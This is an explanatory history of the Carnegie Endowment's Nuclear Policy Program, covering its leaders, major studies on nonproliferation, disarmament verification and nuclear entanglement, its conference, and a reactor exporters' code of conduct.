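# The Carnegie Endowment's Nuclear Policy Program: history, leadership and staff

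## What the program is and how it began

The Nuclear Policy Program is a research group within the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910. Its scholars study how nuclear weapons spread, how governments can limit them and how a war might come to involve them, and they press officials to act on the findings. The Endowment's first long commitment in the field was to arms control, which then mostly meant the United States and the Soviet Union. The program itself grew out of a project on the spread of nuclear weapons. Because of the Endowment's work on arms control, the early history only partly fits the usual account, in which the program's focus has moved from keeping new countries from getting the bomb toward managing the rivalries of countries that have it, and toward new technology.

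### The program today

The program aims to "reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe," according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Policy* page. It works on deterrence and international security, arms control, nonproliferation and nuclear energy. Its five current projects deal with the future of arms control, the renovation of the "nuclear order," the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces, responsible nuclear energy, and the links between climate change and nuclear weapons.

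The wording of the aim is recent. When the program announced the Carnegie Endowment's *2025 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference*, it described its purpose as reducing the risk of "nuclear war" and listed disarmament among its subjects. The current wording uses "catastrophe", a broader term that can include a terrorist's bomb or a reactor accident. It also leaves out "disarmament", but this probably means less than it seems to, because George Perkovich, who led the program for many years, still works there as Japan Chair for a World Without Nuclear Weapons.

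James Acton and Toby Dalton direct the program together. They report to Corey Hinderstein, the Endowment's vice president for studies. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Corey Hinderstein* page, she also oversees two other programs, one on technology and international affairs and one on sustainability, climate and geopolitics. After the Senate confirmed her in 2021, Hinderstein ran the nonproliferation office of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's warheads, and later served as the agency's acting second-in-command. Before that, she was a vice president at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on the same problems.

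Hinderstein, who manages the program's co-directors, reports to the Endowment's president, Avril Haines. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced Haines's appointment in June, and she succeeded Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its eleventh president on 28 September 2026. Haines, a lawyer who studied physics as an undergraduate, was US Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025 and earlier deputy director of the CIA. The Endowment takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the arguments in the program's reports are those of the people who sign them.

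### The basic concepts

Nonproliferation means efforts to stop more states, or non-state groups, from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its central treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT allows five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to have nuclear weapons, bars its other members from acquiring them, and commits all members to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

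Disarmament means reducing nuclear arsenals with the goal of eliminating them. Arms control is less ambitious. It sets agreed limits or rules on weapons that states keep, to lower the risk or cost of competition. A single treaty can serve both purposes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, but left both countries with thousands of other weapons.

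Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would leave the attacker worse off. Strategic stability means that nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or to race to build larger arsenals. It depends heavily on whether each side trusts its forces to survive an attack, and therefore on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. A government that expects to lose those links in the first hour of a war has a reason to use nuclear weapons early.

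Pakistan shows how nonproliferation and strategic stability differ. In the late 1970s, Western governments were trying to stop Pakistan from getting the bomb by keeping it from buying parts for a uranium plant. In 1998, India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. The remaining danger is that one of them will see an advantage in firing first in some future crisis, and blocking a shipment of parts can do little about that.

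### Arms control, and then the new nuclear states

The fullest account of the Endowment's early nuclear work is a backgrounder, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security*. The Corporation, a grant-making foundation that Andrew Carnegie set up in 1911 separately from the Endowment, has paid for part of the work it describes. It has an interest in concluding that the money did good, so its claims of influence need support from other sources.

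The Corporation says the Endowment formed a "close partnership" in the early 1970s with the new Arms Control Association, a group that argues for negotiated limits on weapons. For fourteen years the Endowment housed the association's staff and paid a substantial part of its running costs. The Arms Control Association's *50 Years of History and Accomplishments* describes a closer tie, saying the group began in 1971 as a project of the Endowment and became independent a year later. Its founders included many of the officials who had negotiated the treaties of the 1960s and early 1970s. Its first board chair was William Foster, who helped negotiate the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and then the NPT. Its second was Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of the 1972 agreements limiting strategic arms and missile defenses. The founders cared about the spread of nuclear weapons,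 but much of their work concerned the two superpowers' arsenals.

Leonard Spector, a senior associate at the Endowment, surveyed the countries that might next acquire nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (1984) and *The New Nuclear Nations* (1985). A state can build a bomb from plutonium, which a reprocessing plant extracts from used reactor fuel, or from highly enriched uranium, and Spector's chapter on Pakistan followed its attempts to obtain both. In 1974 Pakistan contracted with a French firm for a reprocessing plant that could handle more than five times the used fuel its only power reactor produced each year and yield enough plutonium for perhaps thirty weapons annually. Because the plant was so much larger than the reactor required, Spector reasoned that it made no economic sense for electricity production. France stopped work under the contract in 1978 after years of American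 pressure.

Pakistan was meanwhile pursuing enriched uranium in secret, in an effort centered on the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. From 1972 to 1975 Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm involved in a uranium enrichment plant at Almelo. Such a plant spins uranium gas in thousands of fast centrifuges to concentrate the isotope that can sustain an explosion. Khan obtained secret designs and lists of equipment, went home, and took charge of building Pakistan's own plant at Kahuta. His buyers then looked for equipment in Europe and North America. A Dutch maker of car transmissions sold them 6,500 hardened steel tubes, and a British firm sold them more than sixty of the electrical devices that regulate a centrifuge's speed. Spector wrote that such sales were arguably within the rules, because the supplier countries' list of sensitive exports did not mention these items.

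Spector (1985), in *The New Nuclear Nations*, added court records from several countries. A West German engineer had sent Pakistan sixty-two truckloads of equipment, which made up a complete plant for producing the gas that centrifuges spin. Police in Montreal caught three men exporting parts labeled "condensers and resistors," apparently on their tenth shipment. Dutch customs officers found a mislabeled American instrument on its way to Pakistan only because a labor dispute had led them to open every package. Spector blamed the weak response on politics. The United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and in 1981 it punished two men only by revoking their export privileges after one of them tried to ship reactor metal as "mountain climbing equipment."

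The Carnegie Corporation of New York overstates the case when it calls this a "prescient" early warning, the first detailed description of the secret nuclear trade, and twenty years ahead of the American government's open condemnation of Khan. The Dutch government had reported on Khan in 1979 and Dutch prosecutors had indicted him in 1983, as Spector recorded. Time magazine also told the story of his espionage in the mid-1980s. More important, Khan became notorious for selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, whereas in Spector's books he is buying it for his own government. Spector wrote in 1985 that the evidence did not point to a "full-scale nuclear black-market," and that most deals ran through networks set up by the purchasing country. He came closest to the later scandal in the 1984 book, where he surmised that Libya, which had reportedly agreed to finance Pakistan's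 program, may have expected technical knowledge in return.

Spector assembled scattered court files, official reports and press stories into one reference, and others soon used it. Physics Today drew on the 1984 survey for its list of countries able to supply nuclear goods, and Time quoted Spector as an authority on Pakistan in the article that described Khan's spying. Besides studying who would get the bomb, he worried about stability among new nuclear powers. The Corporation quotes his warning that countries in the Middle East would be "tempted to strike pre-emptively" at one another's nuclear plants.

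### The visits to North Korea

Selig Harrison, another senior associate, had been a *Washington Post* bureau chief in Asia and had interviewed North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, in 1972. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Harrison, Spector and Edward Meyer, a former US Army chief of staff, went to Pyongyang in 1991 and learned "for the first time" that North Korea was producing weapons-grade plutonium. The 1991 date is almost certainly wrong. *Testimony of Selig S. Harrison on U.S.-D.P.R.K. Relations* (Harrison, 2009) states in its biographical note that he led the delegation in 1992, and the delegation dated its preliminary report 9 May 1992.

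The corrected date makes the discovery more believable but less significant, since the Endowment's visitors seem to have heard about the plutonium only shortly before the public did. North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material that same month. The Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium* reports that, days after the visit, a North Korean diplomat publicly disclosed that his country had made plutonium in what he described as a small experimental device for peaceful research.

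Harrison's 1994 visit came at a far more dangerous moment. North Korea had shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and begun removing fuel rods that held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. The United States "nearly went to war" that June, Sigal writes in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. On 9 June Harrison talked with Kim for three hours. According to Harrison's own biography, he won Kim's agreement in principle to freeze and eventually dismantle the nuclear program in exchange for political and economic concessions. Former president Jimmy Carter arrived a week later and persuaded Kim to begin the freeze at once. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, which held for about eight years.

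It is hard to establish how much of this was Harrison's doing. According to the Corporation, his hosts asked him whether inviting Carter would help, he said yes, and the invitation went out two days later. But Carter already had an invitation. *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes*, a critical paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, dates it to 1991 and attributes the delay to Washington's refusal to approve the trip until early June 1994. Harrison may have encouraged the North Koreans to renew the offer and tried out the terms that Carter later agreed to. The evidence for both points comes mainly from Harrison and the institutions that backed him.

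### The Non-Proliferation Project

By the late 1990s the Endowment had a Non-Proliferation Project with its own director and publications. A note at the back of a Carnegie book by the China specialist Ming Zhang, from about 1999, describes the project. It aimed to provide information and promote efforts against the spread of "weapons of mass destruction," which include chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. It held roundtables and off-the-record talks with officials, circulated policy briefs and kept a website. Its outside funders were the Ford, Kendall, Prospect Hill and W. Alton Jones foundations, the Ploughshares and John Merck funds, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

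The project's main products were two surveys. *Tracking Nuclear Proliferation* was a periodic, book-length review of the whole world that continued the kind of work Spector had done. The other survey, produced with the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California, covered the former Soviet Union, whose collapse had left nuclear weapons in four countries and large stocks of poorly guarded bomb material. *Nuclear Successor States of the Soviet Union* (1998) was its fifth edition. The sixth, *Nuclear Status Report* (June 2001), gave data on Russia's arsenal, its stockpile of nuclear materials and the effect of American aid in securing them. The report's contact details still use the name Non-Proliferation Project, so the project kept that name at least until then.

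The project also had a branch in Moscow, which few other American groups in the field had. The Endowment had committed money to a research center there in 1993, and Alexander Pikayev, a scholar in residence, ran the nonproliferation work from it. He organized seminars and conferences with Russian officials and experts and published two periodicals in Russian. The work was partly meant to get Russians to debate the controls on their own nuclear material.

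### Cirincione and the public

Joseph Cirincione became director in 1998 after nine years on the staff of two committees of the US House of Representatives. He laid out the case for the project's work in *Repairing the Regime*, a book he edited in 2000. He called the NPT, the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and their related agreements the first line of defense, and he argued that they work. President Kennedy had feared that there would be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by the end of the 1960s, but by 1970 there were five recognized ones. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, three of ten countries that had worried experts in the mid-1980s, had since given up their programs.

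Cirincione's opponents were conservatives in Congress, who took the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 as proof that treaties could not stop proliferation and that only missile defense would protect the United States. He answered that the mere talk of missile defenses "stimulates the very arsenals they hope to deter." This argument about arms racing concerns strategic stability as much as nonproliferation. His historical case does not show that treaties are the reason fewer states have the bomb than Kennedy feared, since American alliances, the expense of a weapons program and changes of government also worked against proliferation.

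Cirincione wrote in the chapter that, after the Soviet collapse, "the danger is no longer a global thermonuclear war," a claim that now sounds dated. He expected any use of nuclear weapons to kill fewer people than such a war, though still a horrific number. On that view, it made sense for a nuclear program to spend most of its effort on who else might get the bomb.

Cirincione's biggest change was to the project's reach. The Carnegie Corporation of New York describes an effort to "brand" it as the authoritative source on the subject by improving its website, working more with the media and raising the profile of its conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Joseph Cirincione* page quotes outside praise for his work online from the *National Journal*, a Washington magazine, which in December 2003 called him a "trailblazer" who saw the Web's potential long before others in the field. The site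 was ProliferationNews.org, and the program still publishes a newsletter called Proliferation News. Cirincione also appeared often on American television, and in 2004 the *National Journal* listed him among a hundred people who would play a critical role in the administration's policy debates.

He also produced a successor to Spector's surveys, *Deadly Arsenals*, a reference book on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It came out in 2002, with a second edition in 2005. The Corporation reports, without giving figures, that universities around the world came to use the book in nuclear policy courses, which is plausible for a book of this kind.

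### The conference

The Endowment has given different figures for the age of its conference. It advertised the 2025 meeting as continuing "over 30 years" of such events, and the *2027 Carnegie International Nuclear Policy Conference* as continuing "over 40." Either figure puts the start before Cirincione's arrival, so he built up an existing event. It was then called the Carnegie International Non-Proliferation Conference. The present name replaces "Non-Proliferation" with "Nuclear Policy," which also covers deterrence and arms control. Both the Endowment and the Corporation have described the conference as the premier gathering in the field. Perkovich explained its appeal by saying that some people never enter a session and spend the whole time meeting one another in the hallways.

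The 2025 meeting took place in Washington on 21 and 22 April. The speakers included Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA; Robert Floyd, the head of the organization that monitors nuclear tests; and Louise Richardson, president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Tickets cost from $320 for students and retirees to $1,540 for companies, and online attendance was free. The direct costs were well above what the program took in from fees and grants, and the Endowment covered the difference.

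Six panels on the advance agenda give a rough idea of the field's concerns. Four dealt with countries that already have nuclear weapons, covering American missile defense, China's buildup, Russia's new nuclear doctrine, and whether a nuclear war could stay limited. A fifth was about the fading agreement among the great powers to prevent proliferation, which was also a large part of the sixth, on the revival of nuclear energy. Proliferation was still on the agenda, but this was a real change in emphasis for a meeting that once had "Non-Proliferation" in its name.

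The next conference will be at the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington on 7 and 8 June 2027, and registration will open in mid-January. The program has promised sessions on AI, nuclear energy, space and missile defense. This time everyone will have to attend in person.

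## Compliance and disarmament: George Perkovich's leadership

Before George Perkovich led the program, he directed nuclear grantmaking from 1990 at the W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had helped to pay for the Non-Proliferation Project. Earlier he had written speeches for Senator Joe Biden. His scholarly reputation came from *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), a history of Indian nuclear policymaking that won two academic prizes, according to the Belfer Center's *George Perkovich* page.

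India has long refused to join the NPT, complaining that it divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Perkovich made a milder version of that complaint throughout his work at Carnegie. He thought governments would not keep accepting tougher rules against the spread of nuclear weapons unless the countries that already had them accepted rules too.

### When he led the program

Perkovich joined the Endowment in January 2002. The Carnegie Endowment's *New Carnegie Vice President for Studies* (2002) announced that he would become vice president for studies that September. His later biographies, including the Carnegie Endowment's *George Perkovich* page, date his vice presidency from 2003 through 2024. The announcement is the better evidence for the start date unless the appointment was delayed.

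Perkovich's time as program director is harder to date, and his biographies do not settle it. Joseph Cirincione was still director for nonproliferation in March 2005, when he gave a paper at a conference in Tehran. The Carnegie Endowment's *About the Authors* notes record that he then moved to the Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank. By April 2009 the Carnegie Endowment (2009) listed Perkovich as the program's director, so Perkovich took over between those dates, probably soon after Cirincione left. He still had the job around 2012, when the Carnegie Corporation of New York called him the current director. James Acton and Toby Dalton took over some time after that.

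The program also changed its name under Perkovich, from the Nonproliferation Program to the Nuclear Policy Program, sometime between April 2009 and March 2011. The Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie to Represent U.S. Research for International Nuclear Weapons Commission* (2008) described the program's purpose as shoring up the "rule-based nonproliferation system." But Perkovich and Acton published their study of nuclear abolition that same month, so the program's agenda had already widened before its name changed.

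### Universal Compliance

The first of the three main ideas of these years dates from Cirincione's time as director. *Universal Compliance* (Perkovich, Mathews and colleagues, 2005) proposed a complete strategy against the spread of nuclear weapons. Perkovich wrote it with Cirincione, two others and Jessica Mathews, then the Endowment's president. They released a draft at the June 2004 conference, distributed more than 9,000 copies and took it to fifteen countries, including Iran, Israel and Pakistan. Many European and developing-country readers disliked the word "compliance." With the invasion of Iraq fresh in their minds, they pictured the United States as a "rogue cop."

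*Universal Compliance* criticized the Bush administration's approach to proliferation. Earlier presidents had treated nuclear weapons as the problem, it argued, whereas Bush treated certain governments as the problem and set out to remove them. It credited him with taking enforcement seriously after years in which diplomats had cared more about getting countries to sign treaties. But it warned that an ally today could be a "rogue" state tomorrow, and that terrorists would look for bomb material wherever it was poorly guarded. It therefore argued that the rules had to cover every state, including the three that had never joined the NPT, as well as companies and individuals.

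*Universal Compliance* made one main new demand of countries without nuclear weapons, that no more of them acquire plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In return, the countries that already had such plants would guarantee supplies of reactor fuel on attractive terms. Under the NPT, a country could build these plants, come close to making a weapon, and then leave the treaty without penalty. The report proposed that a state that left should remain responsible for earlier violations and be legally barred from using nuclear equipment it had obtained from abroad as a member.

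The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT would develop no new types of weapon, continue their moratorium on testing and ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The United States and Russia would make their reductions verifiable and irreversible and give their leaders more time to decide whether to launch. Each government would also write a detailed plan for eliminating its arsenal, partly to find out whether elimination was feasible.

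*Universal Compliance* proposed that India, Israel and Pakistan take on the same obligations as the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Other governments would stop demanding that the three disarm first, but would not sell them power reactors. Within months, the United States contradicted this proposal by agreeing to nuclear cooperation with India. A new edition (Perkovich, Mathews and Cirincione, 2007) graded governments on their progress and counted the India deal among the developments challenging the nonproliferation regime.

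The authors treated the obligations as dependent on each other for two reasons. First, both were part of the NPT bargain. When members made the treaty permanent in 1995, 173 states renewed their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states renewed theirs to eliminate their arsenals eventually. Second, inspections, export controls and sanctions need the cooperation of dozens of governments, which bear part of the cost. The five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so the states that enforce the rules also benefit most from them. The authors argued that other governments would have less reason to help if the five ignored their own promises.

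This argument is good on how to win votes for tougher rules but weaker on why particular countries want the bomb. By the authors' count, the number of countries with nuclear weapons or weapons-related programs fell from nineteen in the 1980s to ten in 2004. The superpowers' arsenals shrank over the same years, but the end of the Cold War could explain both trends.

### What abolition would require

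In January 2007 four American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger and the former secretary of state George Shultz, called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. In September 2008 the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, by Perkovich and Acton, a physicist. The paper examined how nuclear weapons could be abolished safely, and mostly left aside whether they should be. It noted that no nuclear-weapon state had even one employee working full time on how to dismantle its whole arsenal verifiably. The Endowment reprinted the paper with seventeen critical essays as *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (2009).

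Politics came first in their sequence. The United States and Russia, which had over 5,000 operational warheads each, would have to make deep cuts before smaller powers could be expected to follow. Regional disputes would have to ease, and Iran and North Korea would have to come back into compliance. Only then would states negotiate a ban. For the warheads that states admit to having, the authors described the following procedure:

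1. Each government declares the location and type of every warhead. Inspectors count the warheads at each site, put a tag similar to a barcode on the containers and check a random sample against the declaration.
2. Inspectors seal the containers, so that they can detect tampering on the way to the dismantlement plant.
3. A radiation detector checks that each container really holds a warhead. Its readings could give away design secrets, so an electronic "information barrier" reduces them to a green or red light.
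4. The owner's technicians take the warhead apart out of the inspectors' sight. Inspectors monitor the exits and periodically sweep the building for hidden parts.
5. The owner converts the uranium and plutonium into forms that reveal nothing about the design and places them under international safeguards. The uranium can be diluted into reactor fuel. Plutonium is harder, and has to be burned in reactors or buried with radioactive waste.

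The detector is the weakest part of the process because somebody has to decide how much plutonium or uranium makes an object a warhead, and the true amounts are secret. If the threshold is four kilograms, the owner of a warhead containing more could remove the excess and still get a green light. Perkovich and Acton thought that enough money and political will could probably solve such problems, but no state had ever verified the whole process for a single warhead. They urged the United States and Russia to try it.

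Undeclared warheads are much harder to find. They are small and easy to shield, and radiation detectors can't pick them up from more than a few meters away. Inspectors could instead compare all the bomb material a country ever made with what it has now, but the records are not good enough. When the United States did this, its records showed 102.3 tonnes of plutonium, but it could find only 99.5. Its highly enriched uranium was 3.2 tonnes short. Perkovich and Acton estimated that the missing material was enough for roughly a thousand warheads, and they considered the American accounts among the best of any nuclear-armed state. A former Chinese official told one of them that the uncertainties in the American and Russian inventories exceeded all the bomb material China had ever produced.

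Surprise inspections would help only if inspectors knew where to look. The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons allows any member to demand a surprise inspection, but none did in the treaty's first eleven years. Inspections are also hard to keep secret. Iran learned of nuclear inspections before the inspectors had left Vienna, because the airline sent its passenger list ahead.

The most encouraging precedent was South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them in the early 1990s. The IAEA could not fully account for its uranium, but South Africa persuaded the world that it had disarmed by opening its sites and records and letting inspectors question its staff. Its government was also new and had no wish to threaten anyone, which would be harder to believe of a great power in the middle of a rivalry.

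How much certainty states would need is disputed. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors only had to be confident that the Soviet Union was hiding fewer than about fifty missiles of the main type, since both sides had thousands of other weapons. If states had almost no warheads left, a few hidden ones would matter much more. But states that had reached such low numbers might also trust each other more than they do now. Perkovich and Acton left the question open.

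### Who would enforce the ban

A violation would probably be ambiguous. Inspectors might find a secret enrichment plant that had not yet made bomb-grade uranium, and its owner would call it peaceful. Other governments would judge the evidence partly by whether the suspect was a friend. The Security Council is the obvious enforcer, but any of its five permanent members could veto action against itself or an ally. India might refuse to disarm without a veto, since China has one, and Pakistan would probably object to India getting one.

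The authors doubted that governments would agree to penalties that took effect automatically once inspectors established a violation, because politicians would fear a false accusation or a forced confrontation with a powerful trading partner. They were more hopeful about limiting the right to leave the treaty, for instance by barring any state that inspectors had caught cheating from withdrawing. They concluded that enforcement would depend on relations among the major powers, above all the United States, Russia and China.

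That is a large concession, because the three governments would need to be on good terms before abolition and stay on good terms afterward. Shultz's answer, which the authors quoted with approval, was that few people in the early 1980s foresaw the peaceful end of the Cold War either.

### The critics

Frank Miller, a former American defense official, argued in the 2009 volume for keeping nuclear weapons. He wrote that they have moderated the behavior of the great powers, and that the political obstacles to abolition are harder to overcome than the technical ones. In their closing essay, Perkovich and Acton trace the disagreement to whether deterrence can work forever. People who expect it to fail one day will place a high value on abolition, since a single failure could be catastrophic. Nobody has the data to settle this. Miller can point to decades without a great-power war, but that record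 is too short to show that the yearly risk is low enough.

Another objection was that a ban would need a world government to police it. In *Nuclear Weapons as Valuable Sources of Deterrence and Stability*, an excerpt from the same essay, Perkovich and Acton (2010) disagreed, writing that states could remain sovereign while using abolition as a "realistic organizing principle" for balancing their relations. This argument is sound, but it doesn't resolve the veto problem.

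Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, questioned whether nonproliferation is linked to disarmament at all. The 2008 paper gives his doubt some support, since it acknowledges that Iran's leaders had not cited other countries' weapons as their reason for defying the Security Council. James Doyle, an American specialist who wanted to end the use of nuclear weapons as instruments of national strategy, complained in *Eyes on the Prize* that "abolition" was still undefined. The 2008 paper had described a range of outcomes, from destroying every weapons plant to keeping some ability to rebuild, without choosing among them.

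Some critics suspected that discussing abolition was a diversion. In *Is Exploring Abolition a Distraction or a Necessity?*, Perkovich and Acton (2010) conceded that the discussion was highly speculative but defended keeping the long-term goal in mind. They had argued in 2008 that governments would not make the necessary changes unless they believed the goal was realistic. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese general, wrote that many countries without nuclear weapons were staying silent because they wondered whether the West's new enthusiasm would last, a doubt that proved largely justified.

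The study changed the terms of discussion. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy, wrote that it had brought research on disarmament to "a new maturity." Its technical half also stood up well to criticism. In their reply, Perkovich and Acton remarked that the critics had said little about verification, which suggests that even the skeptics thought the real dispute was about something else.

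### A code for companies that sell reactors

*Universal Compliance* had called for extending the rules to companies, and from 2008 the program tried this with the firms that export nuclear power plants. In *A common high standard for nuclear power plant exports*, Perkovich and Radzinsky (2013) explained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting governments, restricts sales of technology that could help make weapons, but that no single agreement covers all the risks of selling a reactor. Those risks include accidents, attacks, badly stored waste and bribery.

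Eleven companies negotiated for three years, in seven rounds of talks that began and ended in Brussels. The Endowment convened the meetings with help from outside experts and the law firm Foley Hoag, and the companies worked out the text by consensus. They had a common interest because a disaster at one firm's reactor would hurt sales for all of them. They also needed a host that was not working for a competitor. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Mathews said at the launch that its independence had reassured the companies that nobody was trying to undermine another country's industry.

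The code was drafted by the fall of 2010, but the earthquake and tsunami in Japan delayed the announcement planned for the following spring. The companies finalized the code in May 2011, and nine of them announced it in September. Eco-Business' *Nuclear plant manufacturers developed Principles of Conduct* lists all nine, including Areva of France, Russia's Atomstroyexport and the American firm Westinghouse. One of the nine, Atmea, was a joint venture of two others. The Carnegie Corporation of New York lists China among the countries whose exporters took part in the talks, but no Chinese company was among the first to adopt the code.

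The code covers six subjects, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011): safety, security, environmental protection and spent fuel, compensation for nuclear damage, nonproliferation, and ethics. In the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), the companies commit to exporting strictly within the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and the laws of both the seller's and the buyer's country. They can revise the text, and changes take effect the following January.

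The code of conduct is not legally binding. AFP's *Nuclear plant firms adopt landmark code of conduct* (2011) reported that the system would put pressure on buyers such as Iran "if adhered to." The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* page describes periodic review meetings, arranged by the Endowment, at which the companies judged their own performance. If one of them sold a reactor to a country with no competent safety regulator, the others could complain, but only a government could block the sale. The code is therefore useful mostly as a shared standard that companies can cite when a customer or competitor wants to cut corners. It is also the least typical of Perkovich's projects, since it deals with proliferation and accidents together and places almost no demands on the nuclear-armed states as such.

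### The Japan Chair and the 2025 study

Perkovich gave up the vice presidency in 2024 and returned to disarmament. That March the Carnegie Endowment (2024) created the Japan Chair for a World Without Nuclear Weapons, with support from the Japanese government, and made him its first holder. He is also a senior fellow in the program and a nonresident senior fellow with the Project on Managing the Atom at Harvard's Belfer Center. His next book is about nuclear weapons in the war in Ukraine.

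The chair's first major study was *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (2025), which Perkovich wrote with Fumihiko Yoshida and Michiru Nishida, scholars at Nagasaki University. The three argue that preventing nuclear war depends more on politics than on the number or quality of weapons, and that many people in nuclear policy mistakenly believe the opposite.

They compare three options, each of which assumes that rival states will keep competing. In disarmed competition, the rivals have given up nuclear weapons but still have disputes. In unstabilized competition, they remain armed and have no effective shared restraints. In stabilized competition, they also remain armed but manage the rivalry so that war and arms racing become less likely. This last option is close to what the field calls strategic stability, and it is the only one that looks both tolerable and attainable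 soon.

The case for abolition has changed a good deal since 2008. Perkovich and Acton also started from political conditions, but they spent most of their effort on the later problems of counting warheads, finding hidden ones and punishing cheats. They hoped that serious work on those problems would make the goal more credible. Several governments were warming to abolition at the time, and the immediate aim was to win support for stronger nonproliferation rules. The 2025 study came out when arsenals were growing and the major powers were at odds, and it focuses on those disputes. In effect, it accepts much of Miller's point about politics while keeping the goal he rejected.

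The risk in this approach is that a nuclear-armed government can always say that political conditions are not right. Arms control also does not always have to wait for good relations. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles while they were still adversaries, and inspecting each other's bases gave them some reason for trust. Arms Control Today's *September 2025 Books of Note* (2025) reports that the authors admit their proposal may frustrate supporters of both disarmament and deterrence. Readers of the 2008 drafts had split in much the same way, as some accused Perkovich and Acton of playing down the obstacles and others accused them of listing too many.

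## Entanglement and strategic stability: James Acton and Toby Dalton

James Acton, who wrote the 2008 study of abolition with Perkovich, now directs the program with Toby Dalton. Both men joined it to work mainly on nonproliferation and disarmament. Acton has since become best known for studying how a conventional war between nuclear-armed states could turn nuclear without either side planning it. His work is the main evidence for a shift in the program's agenda toward strategic stability and new technology, though Dalton's career suggests that the older agenda continued.

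### The co-directors

Acton has a doctorate in theoretical physics from Cambridge and was a lecturer at King's College London before he joined the Endowment in October 2008. According to the Endowment's *Carnegie Appoints Leading Expert on Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2008), his research dealt with verifying arms control and with IAEA inspections, and his new job was to concentrate on keeping nuclear energy programs peaceful. He is now writing a book on how advanced non-nuclear weapons could lead to nuclear war, according to the Endowment's *James M. Acton* page.

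Dalton began his career at the Endowment as a project associate. From 2002 to 2010 he worked at the US Department of Energy, where he set up its office in the American embassy in Pakistan and later became acting head of the department's office for nuclear safeguards and security. The Carnegie Endowment's *Toby Dalton joins Carnegie Nuclear Policy Program* (2011) announced his return that March as Perkovich's deputy director.

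The co-directorship began sometime between around 2012, when Perkovich was still director, and 2017, when the contributors' notes in *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) list Acton as co-director. Neither man's biography gives the date. The two divide their subjects loosely, with Acton working on escalation, hypersonic weapons and arms control, and Dalton, according to 38 North's *Toby Dalton* page, on proliferation and nuclear energy, mainly in East and South Asia.

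### What entanglement means

Entanglement refers to how nuclear and non-nuclear forces, and their support systems, have become mixed, so that a conventional conflict can affect nuclear forces. Some missiles and aircraft are dual-use, able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Some bases host both kinds of force, and radars and satellites may serve nuclear and conventional operations at once. Conventional and cyber weapons can also increasingly threaten nuclear forces and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), even where those serve no conventional purpose. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives examples of most of these in China, Russia and the United States.

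According to Acton's *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (2019), the political scientist John Steinbruner seems to have been the first to use the word "entanglement", in 2000. He worried that a small war in Central Europe could damage nearby Russian early-warning radars. The idea is older. Barry Posen, another political scientist, published the book *Inadvertent Escalation* in 1991.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side takes a conventional step for a conventional purpose, and the other sees a threat to its nuclear forces or the start of a nuclear attack and responds by using nuclear weapons. Somebody still decides to fire the first nuclear weapon, but the side that took the earlier step didn't intend to provoke that decision. In deliberate escalation, by contrast, a government that is losing a conventional war might fire one nuclear weapon to frighten its enemy into stopping.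 It could do this even if its nuclear and conventional forces were completely separate.

### From hypersonic weapons to satellites

Acton came to the subject by studying Conventional Prompt Global Strike, the Pentagon's effort to develop conventional weapons that could hit distant targets quickly. The candidates included gliders that maneuver toward the target after a rocket accelerates them to hypersonic speed. Critics mainly feared that Russia would mistake one of these weapons in flight for a nuclear missile. In *Silver Bullet?*, Acton (2013) called this "warhead ambiguity" and argued that other risks were more serious.

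Acton warned that a country might wrongly think a glider was heading for its territory, because gliders can turn. It might also believe its nuclear forces were under attack when the real target was conventional, for instance because one command system served both. Acton was already calling such forces "entangled". He thought the weapons would probably strengthen deterrence as well as raise the risk of escalation. He wanted the Pentagon to decide what it needed them for before it bought any, and to compare them with slower alternatives such as stealth aircraft.

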